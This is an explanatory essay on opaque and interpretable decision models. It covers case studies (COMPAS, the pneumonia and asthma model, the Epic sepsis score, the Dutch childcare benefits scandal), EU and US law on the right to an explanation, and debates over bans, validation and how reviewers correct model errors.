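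## Cases from deployed systems: harm that opacity caused, hid or was blamed for

Deployed systems affect prisoners, patients and families, who have far more at stake than volunteers who misread an explanation in an experiment. But people often blame opacity for harm that had other causes. A model can do harm because it is too complex to check, because its owner keeps it secret, or because nobody tested it properly where it is used. Making a model simpler does little to help outsiders if its owner keeps it secret, and a simple, published model can still be wrong.

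### One wrong answer on a parole form

In July 2016 the New York parole board refused to release Glenn Rodríguez, who had been in prison since he was sixteen for his part in a robbery in which a man died. The board cited a high COMPAS score for prison misconduct, although he had not broken a prison rule for ten years. According to Washington Monthly's *Code of Silence* (2017), the score was probably high because the evaluator had ticked yes instead of no on one question, number 19, which asks whether the prisoner appears to have "notable disciplinary issues".

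Rodríguez worked this out by comparing his form with those of other prisoners. One man's answers matched his except on question 19. Another man's score fell from 8 to 1 on a ten-point scale when staff changed his answer to that question from yes to no. The official who had assessed Rodríguez agreed in writing that his answer should change, but nobody issued a new score, and Rodríguez went back to the board in January 2017 with the old one. He left prison that May. The New York Times' *When a Computer Program Keeps You in Jail* (2017) argues that he might have been released much earlier if he could have examined how the score worked.

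The fault here was secrecy. A published table of points would not have stopped the evaluator from ticking the wrong box, but it would have let Rodríguez recalculate his own score instead of inferring the error's effect from another man's. The developer, Northpointe (now called equivant), says that every agency using COMPAS can see its variables and scoring. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) replies that this access does not extend to the person being scored. According to Washington Monthly, the parole board didn't know how the score worked either.

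Openness might not have got the score corrected, since staff left it unchanged even though they accepted that the answer was wrong. A correct score might not have freed him in 2016 either. Heller, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Toward a Fairer Parole Process*, found that the New York board also denied parole to people with low COMPAS scores, and that the original crime was at least part of the reason in 90% of the interviews they sampled.

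### How many forms contain a mistake

Long forms give staff more chances to make such errors. If each entry has a 1% chance of error, as Rudin assumes, and errors are independent, about 73% of forms with 130 entries would contain at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

That figure overstates the risk to any one COMPAS score. Rudin, Wang and Coker accept that the score for violent reoffending uses at most 26 of the 137 answers, and about 23% of forms (1 − 0.99²⁶) would have a mistake in those. The *Official Response to Science Advances* from equivant, the developer, puts the number of inputs to the risk score at six, which would lower the share to about 6%. But this count may treat a group of answers as one input. The developer describes five inputs to the violence score, three of which are scales that combine those 26 answers. Staff can mistype any of the answers, though not every mistake would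 change the final score.

A simple, public scoring system does not prevent data-entry errors. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) describes a Californian defendant who was scored with such a system after someone entered his criminal history as much shorter than it was. The court released him, and he murdered a bystander before his trial.

They also found people in Broward County, Florida, with long or serious criminal records and the lowest possible COMPAS score, and suspect that staff entered these people's details wrongly or left them out. But the criminal records could be wrong instead. The news organisation ProPublica compiled them by matching names and dates of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of the 400 cases it checked, so a person with a low score may have been matched with someone else's convictions. Outsiders can't tell which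 explanation is right without the original forms and the scoring formula.

### The dispute over COMPAS and race

ProPublica had collected those records to test whether COMPAS was biased. It obtained the scores through a public records request and compared them with arrests over the following two years. The table uses the counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, which groups medium and high scores as "higher risk".

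| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Rated higher risk, among those who did not reoffend | 45% | 23% |
| Rated low risk, among those who did reoffend | 28% | 48% |
| Reoffended, among those rated higher risk | 63% | 59% |

These figures can be calculated without the formula, so secrecy did not hide the disparity. Northpointe rejected the charge of bias, relying on a different definition of fairness. As the last row shows, people rated higher risk reoffended at roughly the same rate in both groups. When the groups' overall reoffending rates differ, a score that meets this standard will usually have different error rates for each group. Rudin, Wang and Coker add that a model using only age would be as unfair as COMPAS by ProPublica's measure.

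ProPublica also tried to show what drove the scores. It fitted a logistic regression, a weighted sum of factors that predicts a yes/no outcome, to the ratings of 6,172 defendants. Black defendants were 45% more likely than white defendants to get a higher-risk rating when age, sex, prior offences, type of charge and later reoffending were held constant. This regression is a surrogate model, and it can match many of the ratings without using the factors that COMPAS uses.

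The main objection concerns age. Rudin, Wang and Coker fault ProPublica for assuming that the score changes with age in a straight line. The regression ProPublica published sorts people into three age bands instead (under 25, 25 to 45, and over 45), but it has a similar weakness because it treats everyone in the middle band as the same age. Rudin, Wang and Coker estimate that the raw score for general reoffending falls by about 0.8 between the ages of 25 and 45, twice as much as between 18 and 25. Suppose a score used only age, and rated people from 25 to 34 as higher risk and people from 35 to 45 as low risk. If 60% of the Black defendants in the band were under 35, against 40% of the white ones, Black defendants would be 50% more likely to get a higher-risk rating, although race played no part in the score. In the Broward data, Black defendants do tend to be younger than white defendants.

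The developer's own account of the score was also incomplete. Its guide for practitioners gives the violence score as an equation in which age is multiplied by a fixed weight. Rudin, Wang and Coker tested this by plotting raw scores against age. At most ages, they reasoned, someone in the data should have no record and the least risky answers, so the lowest scores should show the effect of age alone. Under the equation, those scores would lie on a straight line, but they curved, falling by about 0.2 a year up to the age of 22 and by only 0.025 a year after 48. A year of age therefore seems to count about eight times as much for a 20-year-old as for a 50-year-old. Northpointe replied that the equation was "clearly informal" and not a technical description, but a judge or journalist reading the guide had no way to know that.

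The three researchers subtracted the estimated effect of age from the general score, then tested whether race helped to predict the remainder. Including race reduced the typical error of their best model only from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history. But they had none of the 22 answers about work, education and drug use, some of which could stand in for race, and their models left much of the score unexplained. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a rejoinder by criminologists, also concludes that ProPublica failed to show racial bias, but this does not show that there was none. A published formula would have settled how the score uses age and which answers matter, though people would still have disagreed about which error rates are fair.

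Secrecy can also hide a feature that no outsider thought to look for. Washington Monthly reports that New York City's medical examiner long refused to disclose the code of its DNA-analysis software. When a federal judge ordered the office to release the code to one defendant, expert witnesses soon found an undisclosed function likely to help prosecutors.

### Pneumonia patients with asthma

Complexity was the problem in a medical project of the mid-1990s. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen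 patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

The project also tested a method that produces readable rules, and one of the rules was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Patients with asthma in the data did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to send patients with asthma home would have taken away the treatment that kept them alive.

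The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They knew how to correct it, but not what else the networks might have learned. For instance, pregnant women might also have survived more often because they received extra care. So the researchers chose logistic regression, where they could change the weight on asthma. The networks never guided anyone's treatment, so this was a near miss.

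An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the problem. The test patients with asthma had received the same intensive care, so a model that rated asthma as protective would have scored better. Whether the pattern is a fault depends on how people use the model. In his talk *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) said such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment. Insurers can use it because they want to know what happens to patients under normal care, but a doctor has to decide what care to give.

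The asthma case is better evidence for interpretable models than anything in the COMPAS dispute. Publishing a neural network's weights would not have revealed the asthma pattern, and a developer querying the network would have had to think of asthma first. Because the rule was readable, people noticed the pattern without looking for it. They still needed enough medical knowledge to see that it was dangerous, and they could have missed a harmful pattern that sounded plausible.

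The cautious choice was also less accurate. On the dataset with the widest gap, logistic regression wrongly ranked 23% of pairs of patients, compared with the network's 14%, and nobody knows how many patients a better ranking would have helped. Later methods reduced this loss of accuracy. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model, with a readable curve for each input and a few charts for pairs of inputs, on records of pneumonia patients from the same project. Its AUC was 0.857, slightly above that of two opaque methods. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, but the researchers could delete or redraw any of those curves.

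### The Epic sepsis score

Epic supplies electronic records to many US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model to warn staff when a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model was a logistic regression, which is simple enough to publish as a list of weights, but Epic kept it proprietary.

Epic had reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, but a University of Michigan study published in 2021 found an AUC of 0.63. According to research cited in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, the model caught only 33% of sepsis cases among admitted patients at the standard alert threshold, and 12% of its alerts were correct. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83 in outside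 tests, so in at least one setting the model did worse than guessing.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) suggest some reasons in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model used antibiotics as a predictor, so its score could rise because a doctor had already begun treating an infection. A hospital that saw the list of weights might have spotted this, but it could not have learned from the list how many cases the model missed on the hospital's own wards. To find that out, the hospital had to compare predictions with outcomes, which it could do without seeing inside the model. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly adopt sepsis tools without making this comparison.

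In 2022 Epic released a second version, made of many decision trees, that is more complex than the first and just as proprietary. Across 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, Wong and colleagues found that the new version predicted better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The added complexity may not explain the improvement, because Epic had also corrected earlier faults in its method and let hospitals tune the model to their own patients. Still, a hospital that chose the simpler version would have had less accurate warnings. In August 2025 more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

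The improved figures also need careful interpretation. Tuttle and colleagues tested an untuned copy of the new version on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area. When they counted each stay once, using its highest relevant score, the AUC was 0.86, with about six false alerts for every true one. When they judged the predictions hour by hour, which is closer to what staff experience, the AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Thresholds also do not transfer easily between hospitals. In the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 out of 100.

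None of these studies measured how many patients died because the model failed to flag their sepsis, and doctors can recognise sepsis without it. The studies show that the model performed poorly and produced a heavy burden of false alarms, and that the remedy for both was local testing.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly pursued tens of thousands of parents over childcare allowances. From 2013 it used a self-learning risk model to pick applications for manual checks. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the model treated a lack of Dutch nationality as a sign of risk. The officials who did the checks saw a high score but not the reasons for it, so they could not tell parents why they were under suspicion, and parents had nothing specific to dispute.

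The model only selected people for a check. The financial ruin came later, from the authority's interpretation of the law. Parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs lost the entire allowance. A family that received €10,000 but could not document €500 of its own payments might have to return all €10,000. The country's highest administrative court accepted this approach until October 2019. Officials also labelled many parents as deliberate or grossly negligent offenders on little evidence, and then refused them affordable repayment plans.

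Officials harmed some families without using the model. In 2014 they stopped the allowances of several hundred families because they suspected the childminding agency that the families used. That episode helped the parents' lawyer, the national ombudsman, journalists and a few members of parliament to expose the scandal. In December 2020 a parliamentary inquiry blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts, and the government resigned the following month.

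A readable model would have let the officials doing the checks see that nationality had raised a score, and some of them might have objected. But the authority had supplied nationality as an input, and a one-line rule to check foreigners first would have been clear but just as discriminatory. Opacity made the selection harder to challenge, but a family would have faced the demand for full repayment however officials had selected it.

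### How common such harm is

These cases cannot show how often opaque models do harm. Several came to light by luck: Florida has strong open-records laws, Rodríguez knew prisoners who would show him their forms, and the pneumonia project happened to test readable rules alongside its neural networks. Similar harm elsewhere may have gone unnoticed, particularly where the model is secret. But reporters look for striking failures and rarely cover scores that work well. To estimate a rate, researchers would need to take a representative sample of systems and count both their good and bad decisions.

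They would also need to know what would have happened without the model. *An algorithmic assessment of parole decisions* used a combination of machine-learning models, too complex for anyone to read, to predict arrests among people released on parole in New York between 2012 and 2015. It estimates that the board could have more than doubled its release rate without an increase in arrests. If so, human judgement kept many people in prison needlessly, and no database of AI failures lists them. However, the estimate comes from past records, not a trial of the model in use.

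*Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026), a draft evaluation for a New Mexico jail, cites recent research in which risk scores were, on balance, more accurate and less biased than unstructured professional judgement. This supports using a risk score, but it doesn't justify accepting one whose workings are secret. Hundreds of jurisdictions use COMPAS even though its weights are still proprietary and a list of three rules predicted rearrest about as well in Broward County.

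## Laws and court rulings: what counts as an adequate explanation

Glenn Rodríguez had to compare forms with other prisoners to work out how COMPAS treated one of his answers. But EU and US law both entitle people who are refused credit to an explanation, so lawmakers, regulators and judges have had to decide how short that explanation can be and how closely it must match the model.

### A refused phone contract in Vienna

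An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer called CK in the court papers. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK's attempts to find out why she had failed the assessment led to a major ruling on explanations, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which interprets EU law for national courts.

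CK relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which entitles anyone significantly affected by a fully automated decision to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA, the CJEU had largely ruled out the defence that a credit agency only calculates a score and its client makes the decision. The law firm Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* explains that a score counts as an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract.

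The Austrian data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain its assessment of CK. The company had already sent her a score and told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. It challenged the order in court, arguing that trade secrecy protected any further information. In October 2019 a federal court held that the company's account did not let CK understand how it had arrived at her score. That decision became final, but the company told her nothing more, and the city authority responsible for enforcement concluded that the company had done enough. CK then took the city to court.

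The account also appeared to be false. The score CK received showed very good credit standing, yet the refusal was based on an assessment that she could not pay €10 a month. The Vienna court hearing her new case feared that the right to an explanation would be worthless if people could not check the explanation, because any company could then give incorrect information.

The court's expert thought CK needed her own data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the company would also have to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. For example, the company might claim that age and address counted equally. CK would have good reason to doubt this if scores differed greatly between people who differed only in address,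 but barely between people who differed only in age. But the list could reveal other people's data, and the company regarded its method as a trade secret. The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this information CK was entitled to see.

### Brief, but true of the calculation actually used

The CJEU held that people in CK's position have "a genuine right to an explanation". A company must explain, concisely and in a way that is easy to understand, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data to reach the result. The judges noted that the word for "meaningful" suggests usefulness in the Dutch version of the GDPR, relevance in the Romanian and importance in the Spanish, and they treated these meanings as complementary.

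Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The formula that the Vienna expert wanted would therefore not have been an adequate explanation by itself. But a company cannot refuse to explain a calculation on the grounds that it is complex. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used and, according to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), how it used them.

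The judges based these requirements on the explanation's purpose. The GDPR lets people contest an automated decision and give their point of view, which they can hardly do without knowing the reasons for it. An accurate explanation does not help them if it is too technical to follow. If it describes the wrong calculation, however clearly, it leads them to contest something that never happened.

The CJEU suggested that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. In the two-out-of-three loan model, the lender could tell the refused applicant that she would have been approved if her debt had been low. The statement is short and exactly true, and the lender can confirm it by changing one input and running the model again, however complex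 the model is.

One such statement may not satisfy the whole duty. An applicant who is told that low debt would have got her approved does not learn that the lender also used her income. The CJEU said only that a national court "could" accept such an explanation, and did not say how many changes a company must describe or who should choose them.

The requirement to describe the procedure actually applied could cause problems for companies that take their reasons from surrogate models. The ruling does not discuss surrogates, and a court might accept reasons from one if they also held for the original model. But Dun & Bradstreet could not meet its duty by describing an equal weighting that had produced a different result. If the Vienna court found that the two results differed, the company would have to explain how it had reached the one used against CK.

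### Letting a judge see the formula

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU held that a country cannot have such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A company that claims secrecy must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs those interests and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's data, such as the list of comparison scores.

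The law can therefore give the customer a short account of a decision and let a judge or regulator demand an exact one to check it against. With the formula and CK's data, an expert could recalculate her score and see whether equal weighting produced it. CK could not have done this herself, and she had grounds for suspicion only because the company had sent her a very good score after a refusal. If it had sent a low score with an equally false account of the weighting, nothing in the letter would have looked wrong.

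This safeguard depends on someone bringing a case and persisting with it. CK won her first court decision in October 2019. The CJEU ruled more than five years later, in February 2025, and her dispute then went back to Vienna to be decided. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract, so most short explanations will probably never be compared with the formula behind them.

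The rules may also change. In August 2026 the European Parliament was still considering a separate regulation that would amend the GDPR (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The GDPR right that CK used covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. The EU's AI Act adds a right that can also cover decisions people make with a model's help. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 86*, applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

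Annex III of the Act lists these systems. They include ones used in employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services, though Article 86 excludes those used in critical infrastructure.

Explaining a system's role in a decision requires information that no attribution method can supply. If a loan officer refuses a loan after seeing a risk score and reading a letter from the applicant's employer, the applicant needs to know whether the score decided the matter or was one of several considerations. The answer depends on how the bank works as well as on the model. The phrase "main elements" also allows the bank to leave out minor ones, but Article 86 does not define which are main.

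People can start using the right in Article 86 in December 2027, although the AI Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026 and Article 86 is not among the exceptions listed in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. An amending law adopted in summer 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk. For systems listed in Annex III, those rules now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. The European Commission's *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2025), a presentation to member states while the delay was still a proposal, explained that Article 86 might already apply during the delay but would have no practical effect, because no system would yet count as high-risk.

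Even then, under the amended text on EUR-Lex, the Act applies to high-risk systems already in use before that date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that introduces a model in 2026 and doesn't significantly change its design therefore appears to fall outside Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not their design changes.

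Article 86 also does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups, concludes in its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that Article 86 therefore does not apply where the GDPR right does. It argues that the reasoning in CK's case should guide the interpretation of both rights. It wants official guidelines to require companies to explain significant decisions without waiting for a request, and warns that without guidance the right could become a formality. These are a campaigning organisation's proposals, and Article 86 itself requires an explanation only when someone asks for one.

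### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders who refuse someone credit to give that person the specific, principal reasons for the decision. The word "principal" lets a lender leave out minor factors. Barocas and colleagues noted that in practice lenders give no more than four reasons.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator for consumer finance, issued two circulars on how this duty applies to opaque models. Circular 2022-03 dealt with models so complex that the lender cannot accurately identify its reasons for refusing an applicant. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, reports that the bureau still expected the lender to give precise reasons. On that reading, a lender cannot lawfully rely on a model to refuse applicants if it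 cannot find out the reasons for the refusals.

The CFPB's second circular, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023–03* (2024), considered how lenders with AI or other complex models should use the checklist of common reasons in Regulation B's sample forms. According to *CFPB issues guidance on credit denials by lenders using AI* (2023), from ICBA, a trade association for community banks, a lender must give specific and accurate reasons and cannot simply use the checklist if it does not reflect the actual reason.

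Suppose a model counts frequent cash withdrawals against an applicant, but the lender's checklist says nothing about spending habits. An employee might tick "insufficient income" as the closest option. The notice would then be false even if the lender had correctly identified what drove the model. A better explanation method would not prevent this, because the error arises when the employee chooses a standard phrase to describe the result.

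The CFPB has since withdrawn both circulars. On 12 May 2025 it withdrew many of the guidance documents it had issued since 2011 (CFPB, 2025). The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* page lists the 2022 circular, and PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review* lists the 2023 one. SBA Office of Advocacy's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions* (2025), a notice from a US government office that represents small businesses, says the withdrawals were not necessarily final because the bureau was still reviewing its guidance.

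The circulars interpreted the Act and Regulation B, so withdrawing them left both in force. Lenders still have to give specific, principal reasons. But an applicant who receives a vague or false notice can no longer cite either circular as the bureau's current position on opaque models. She would have to argue from the law itself that a lender's ignorance of its own model is no excuse.

### What the two systems let a company leave out

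The EU and US rules both let a company simplify an explanation by leaving things out, but not by making it false. In Kulesza and colleagues' terms, the rules require soundness but accept less than full completeness. The CJEU ruled, and the withdrawn US circulars also stated, that a company cannot use its model's complexity as an excuse.

The US and EU rules differ in how much a company can omit. A US notice need only list the principal factors. Under the EU ruling, a company can leave out the details of the calculation, but the person should be able to understand which of her data it used. The explanation should also be concise, and a full list of inputs for a model with 300 of them would hardly be. The court did not explain how to meet both demands, though a company could perhaps group the inputs under headings such as "payment history" and "address".

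A US lender only has to give true reasons for each refusal, so the mathematical limits on short explanations of whole models hardly affect it. These limits matter more for the EU duty, which extends to the principles behind the calculation, because any brief statement of a complex model's principles will have exceptions. The CJEU did not say how many exceptions would make such a statement untrue.

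Neither system sets a numerical standard of faithfulness, such as requiring a surrogate to agree with the model in 95% of cases. An average would suit a regulator approving an explanation method, but it poorly suits a duty owed to each person, because a method that is accurate on average can still give someone a false notice.

The lack of a number also leaves lenders uncertain. In the loan model, "high debt" would probably be acceptable as one of the reasons in a US notice. It is much more doubtful as an account of the principles the lender applied, because the model approves a quarter of applicants with high debt.

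### Using attribution scores to choose the reasons

A lender with an opaque model could run SHAP on every refusal and put the factors with the most negative scores in the notice. But attribution methods disagree with each other, and the notice might also name a factor the model never used.

Suppose a model refuses everyone with high debt, approves everyone else and ignores income. Half of all applicants have low incomes, and 80% of them have high debt, compared with 20% of other applicants, so the average chance of approval is 0.5. One refused applicant has a low income and high debt. If SHAP adds her income first, her expected chance of approval falls from 0.5 to 0.2, because only 20% of people with low incomes have low debt. Adding her debt then lowers it to 0. If SHAP adds her debt first, the chance falls from 0.5 to 0, and adding her income doesn't change it. Averaging the two orders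 gives −0.35 for debt and −0.15 for income.

A lender that listed both negative scores would wrongly tell her that low income was one of its reasons, when the model would have refused her at any income. The score of −0.15 reflects a real pattern among the applicants, but the law requires the lender to give its own reasons. Lenders that habitually fill all four spaces on a notice are more likely to make this error, because they include factors with small scores.

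The common approximation that treats inputs as independent instead gives −0.5 for debt and 0 for income, which correctly describes the model even though the assumption about the applicants is wrong. Two lenders that both use SHAP could therefore send the same applicant different reasons because of a software setting that the applicant and the lender's compliance staff may not know about.

A lender can also turn accurate reasons into wrong advice. Suppose an applicant meets none of the three conditions in the two-out-of-three loan model. If half of all applicants meet each condition independently, SHAP assigns −1/6 each to her unsteady income, high debt and short history. A notice listing all three would be accurate, because each counted against her. But if the lender followed the CJEU's suggestion and told her that lower debt would have changed the result, that would be false, because she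 would still meet only one condition and she needs two.

A lender can catch both errors by testing the reasons on the model before it sends the notice. It changes each listed fact to a more favourable value, alone and in combination with the others, and runs the model again. Four reasons give 15 combinations, which a computer can usually test quickly. In the debt-only example, changing income never makes a difference, so the lender can delete income from the notice. In the second example, no single change reverses the refusal but any two do, and the lender can tell the applicant this.

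The test requires access to the model, so a lender that buys its scores from another company, as the Austrian phone operator did, may be unable to run it. The lender would then have to rely on the reasons its supplier provides, although US law makes the lender responsible for the contents of the notice sent to the applicant.

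## Arguments about weighing the risks: when a simple but imperfect account is good enough

A lender can keep false reasons out of its refusal notices by testing them on the model. But the law leaves lenders largely free to choose an opaque model, and it does not settle how much an explanation may simplify. Writers on these choices disagree partly about facts, such as how often reviewers catch a model's mistakes, and partly about what an explanation is for.

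### Rudin's conditional ban

Rudin proposes a rule that would bar anyone from deploying an opaque model for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable one performed equally well. She also offers a weaker rule, under which a company introducing an opaque model would have to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, reads Rudin more broadly, as saying that people should stop using opaque models altogether when the stakes are high, and the title of Rudin's paper does suggest this.

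Rudin also argues that companies that profit from opaque models have little reason to design them carefully or make them easy to use, because the companies do not bear the harm when a mistyped answer adds years to someone's prison sentence. Her other example is an air-quality model from a company called BreezoMeter, which Google used during the Californian wildfires of 2018. The model rated the air as ideal for outdoor activities while other models showed dangerous pollution and people found their cars covered in ash. Rudin says that outsiders will never learn why the model failed, because it is secret. They did learn that it had failed, though, by comparing its ratings with those of other models and with the ash.

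Critics object that a ban would sacrifice accuracy. Babic, Gerke and colleagues argue in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) that requiring interpretable models would in effect mean giving up deep learning, including for image recognition and genetic analysis, where it may do much better. Rudin's rule avoids this objection because it applies only where an interpretable model does equally well. She concedes that too broad a ban could drive companies away from useful work.

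The condition also requires someone to decide what counts as equal performance. If an opaque model is 92% accurate and a readable one 91.5%, a strict reading of the rule permits the opaque model, even if doctors would make better decisions with the readable one. Read this way, the rule would seldom apply to tabular data, where the best opaque models now tend to have a small lead. The weaker rule is easier to defend because it needs no definition of equality and gives a hospital or regulator the figures to judge whether half a point of accuracy is worth losing a readable model.

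### Medicines that work for unknown reasons

Babic and colleagues distrust post-hoc explanations as much as Rudin does, but for most medical uses they would keep the opaque model and stop requiring the explanation. They argue that an explanation taken from a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the opaque one, may have no causal connection with the prediction, so doctors get only "ersatz understanding", the false impression that they know how the opaque model works. Changing a few pixels of a scan can produce a different explanation. And if regulators approved only models that a surrogate could imitate well, they might exclude some of the most accurate ones.

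They want regulators to ask how well a model performs in the hands of its intended users, and to rely more on clinical trials, at least for riskier devices. Doctors already prescribe drugs on this basis. Many know little about the trials behind a drug, but they know that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it and that other experts keep checking it. The philosopher Alex John London made a similar argument in 2019, which *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2023) sets out and criticises. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain, and that nobody is sure why lithium steadies mood. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless they bring patients some benefit that outweighs the lost accuracy.

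Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam take a similar position, which Holm (2023) calls the Validation View in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. They want developers to test a model on as many different populations as possible and to show that it improves patients' health without disproportionately harming marginalised groups. They think explanations are useful while developers are building a model, but do not justify trusting an individual output.

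Plausible reasons have misled doctors before. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. A doctor who accepts a model's output because its explanation sounds sensible could make the same kind of mistake.

However, the comparison with medicines holds only if someone has run the trials. Babic and colleagues themselves reported in 2021 that the FDA had cleared most medical AI devices through a procedure that requires only substantial equivalence to a device already on the market, and usually no clinical trial. Hospitals that bought these devices therefore usually lacked both an explanation and the trial evidence that was supposed to replace it.

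Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, adds that trial results carry over to new settings less reliably for models than for drugs. Doctors can often expect a drug to have similar effects elsewhere if its trial included all the relevant groups of patients. But a model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the staff label data differently or use another camera. Grote describes a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during training, but in a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting produced many images that it could not grade.

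Supporters of testing can reply that each hospital should test the model on its own patients, and keep doing so, as hospitals could have done with the Epic sepsis score without seeing inside it. Grote accepts that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work in new places. But local testing takes time, and patients may be harmed before the results are in. Grote cites models that diagnosed Covid-19 from chest X-rays partly by text on the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Anyone who knew this could have predicted trouble before using the models on patients. So an explanation can add to testing even if it cannot replace it.

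Holm considers an example from Bjerring and Busch in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer and puts removing both breasts first. Holm objects that a doctor who can say only that the system is accurate cannot help the woman decide.

That is true, but an account of the system's calculations might not help her much either. She needs to know how each treatment would probably affect her survival and daily life, which she can learn from trials. She also needs to know what outcome the system uses to rank treatments, and its developer can tell her doctor this without explaining the network. If the ranking is based only on the chance of surviving five years, she might reasonably choose the second treatment on the list. An explanation of her ranking would matter more if the ranking depended on something particular to her, such as a test result that might be wrong.

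### From accurate models to accurate decisions

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard respond to London that a preference for the most accurate model could also lead to deaths. Patients benefit from an accurate model only if doctors use it well, and doctors may ignore a model they don't understand. They describe research on *algorithmic aversion*, the habit of rejecting a program's advice even after it has proved reliable. It is most common among experts, people who have seen the program make even a small mistake, and people who find it opaque.

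A less accurate interpretable model can lead to better decisions than an opaque one if reviewers correct enough of its errors. In an invented example, an opaque model gets 8% of cases wrong and reviewers correct 10% of those errors, which leaves 7.2%. An interpretable model gets 10% wrong, but reviewers can follow its reasoning and correct 30% of the errors, which leaves 7.0%, a slightly better result. The break-even correction rate for the interpretable model is 28%, since 10% × (1 − 0.28) = 7.2%. Below that rate, the opaque model is the better choice.

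Reviewers can also overrule a model when it is right. If *e* is the model's error rate, *c* the share of errors that reviewers correct and *w* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly overturn, then

final error rate = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w.

If reviewers of the interpretable model overturn just 1% of its correct outputs, the total rises by 0.9 percentage points to 7.9%, worse than the opaque model's 7.2%. The table shows the same invented figures for 10,000 cases. In the final row, reviewers of the opaque model also overturn 1% of its correct outputs.

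| Invented case | Model's errors | Errors corrected | Correct outputs overturned | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 800 | 80 | 0 | 720 |
| Interpretable | 1,000 | 300 | 0 | 700 |
| Interpretable, 1% wrongly overturned | 1,000 | 300 | 90 | 790 |
| Opaque, 1% wrongly overturned | 800 | 80 | 92 | 812 |

If both groups of reviewers wrongly overrule correct outputs, the interpretable model is ahead again. The ranking is fragile because correct outputs greatly outnumber errors, so overruling even a small share of them cancels much of the benefit. If reviewers of the opaque model never make this mistake, the interpretable model loses its advantage once its reviewers overrule more than about one correct output in 450.

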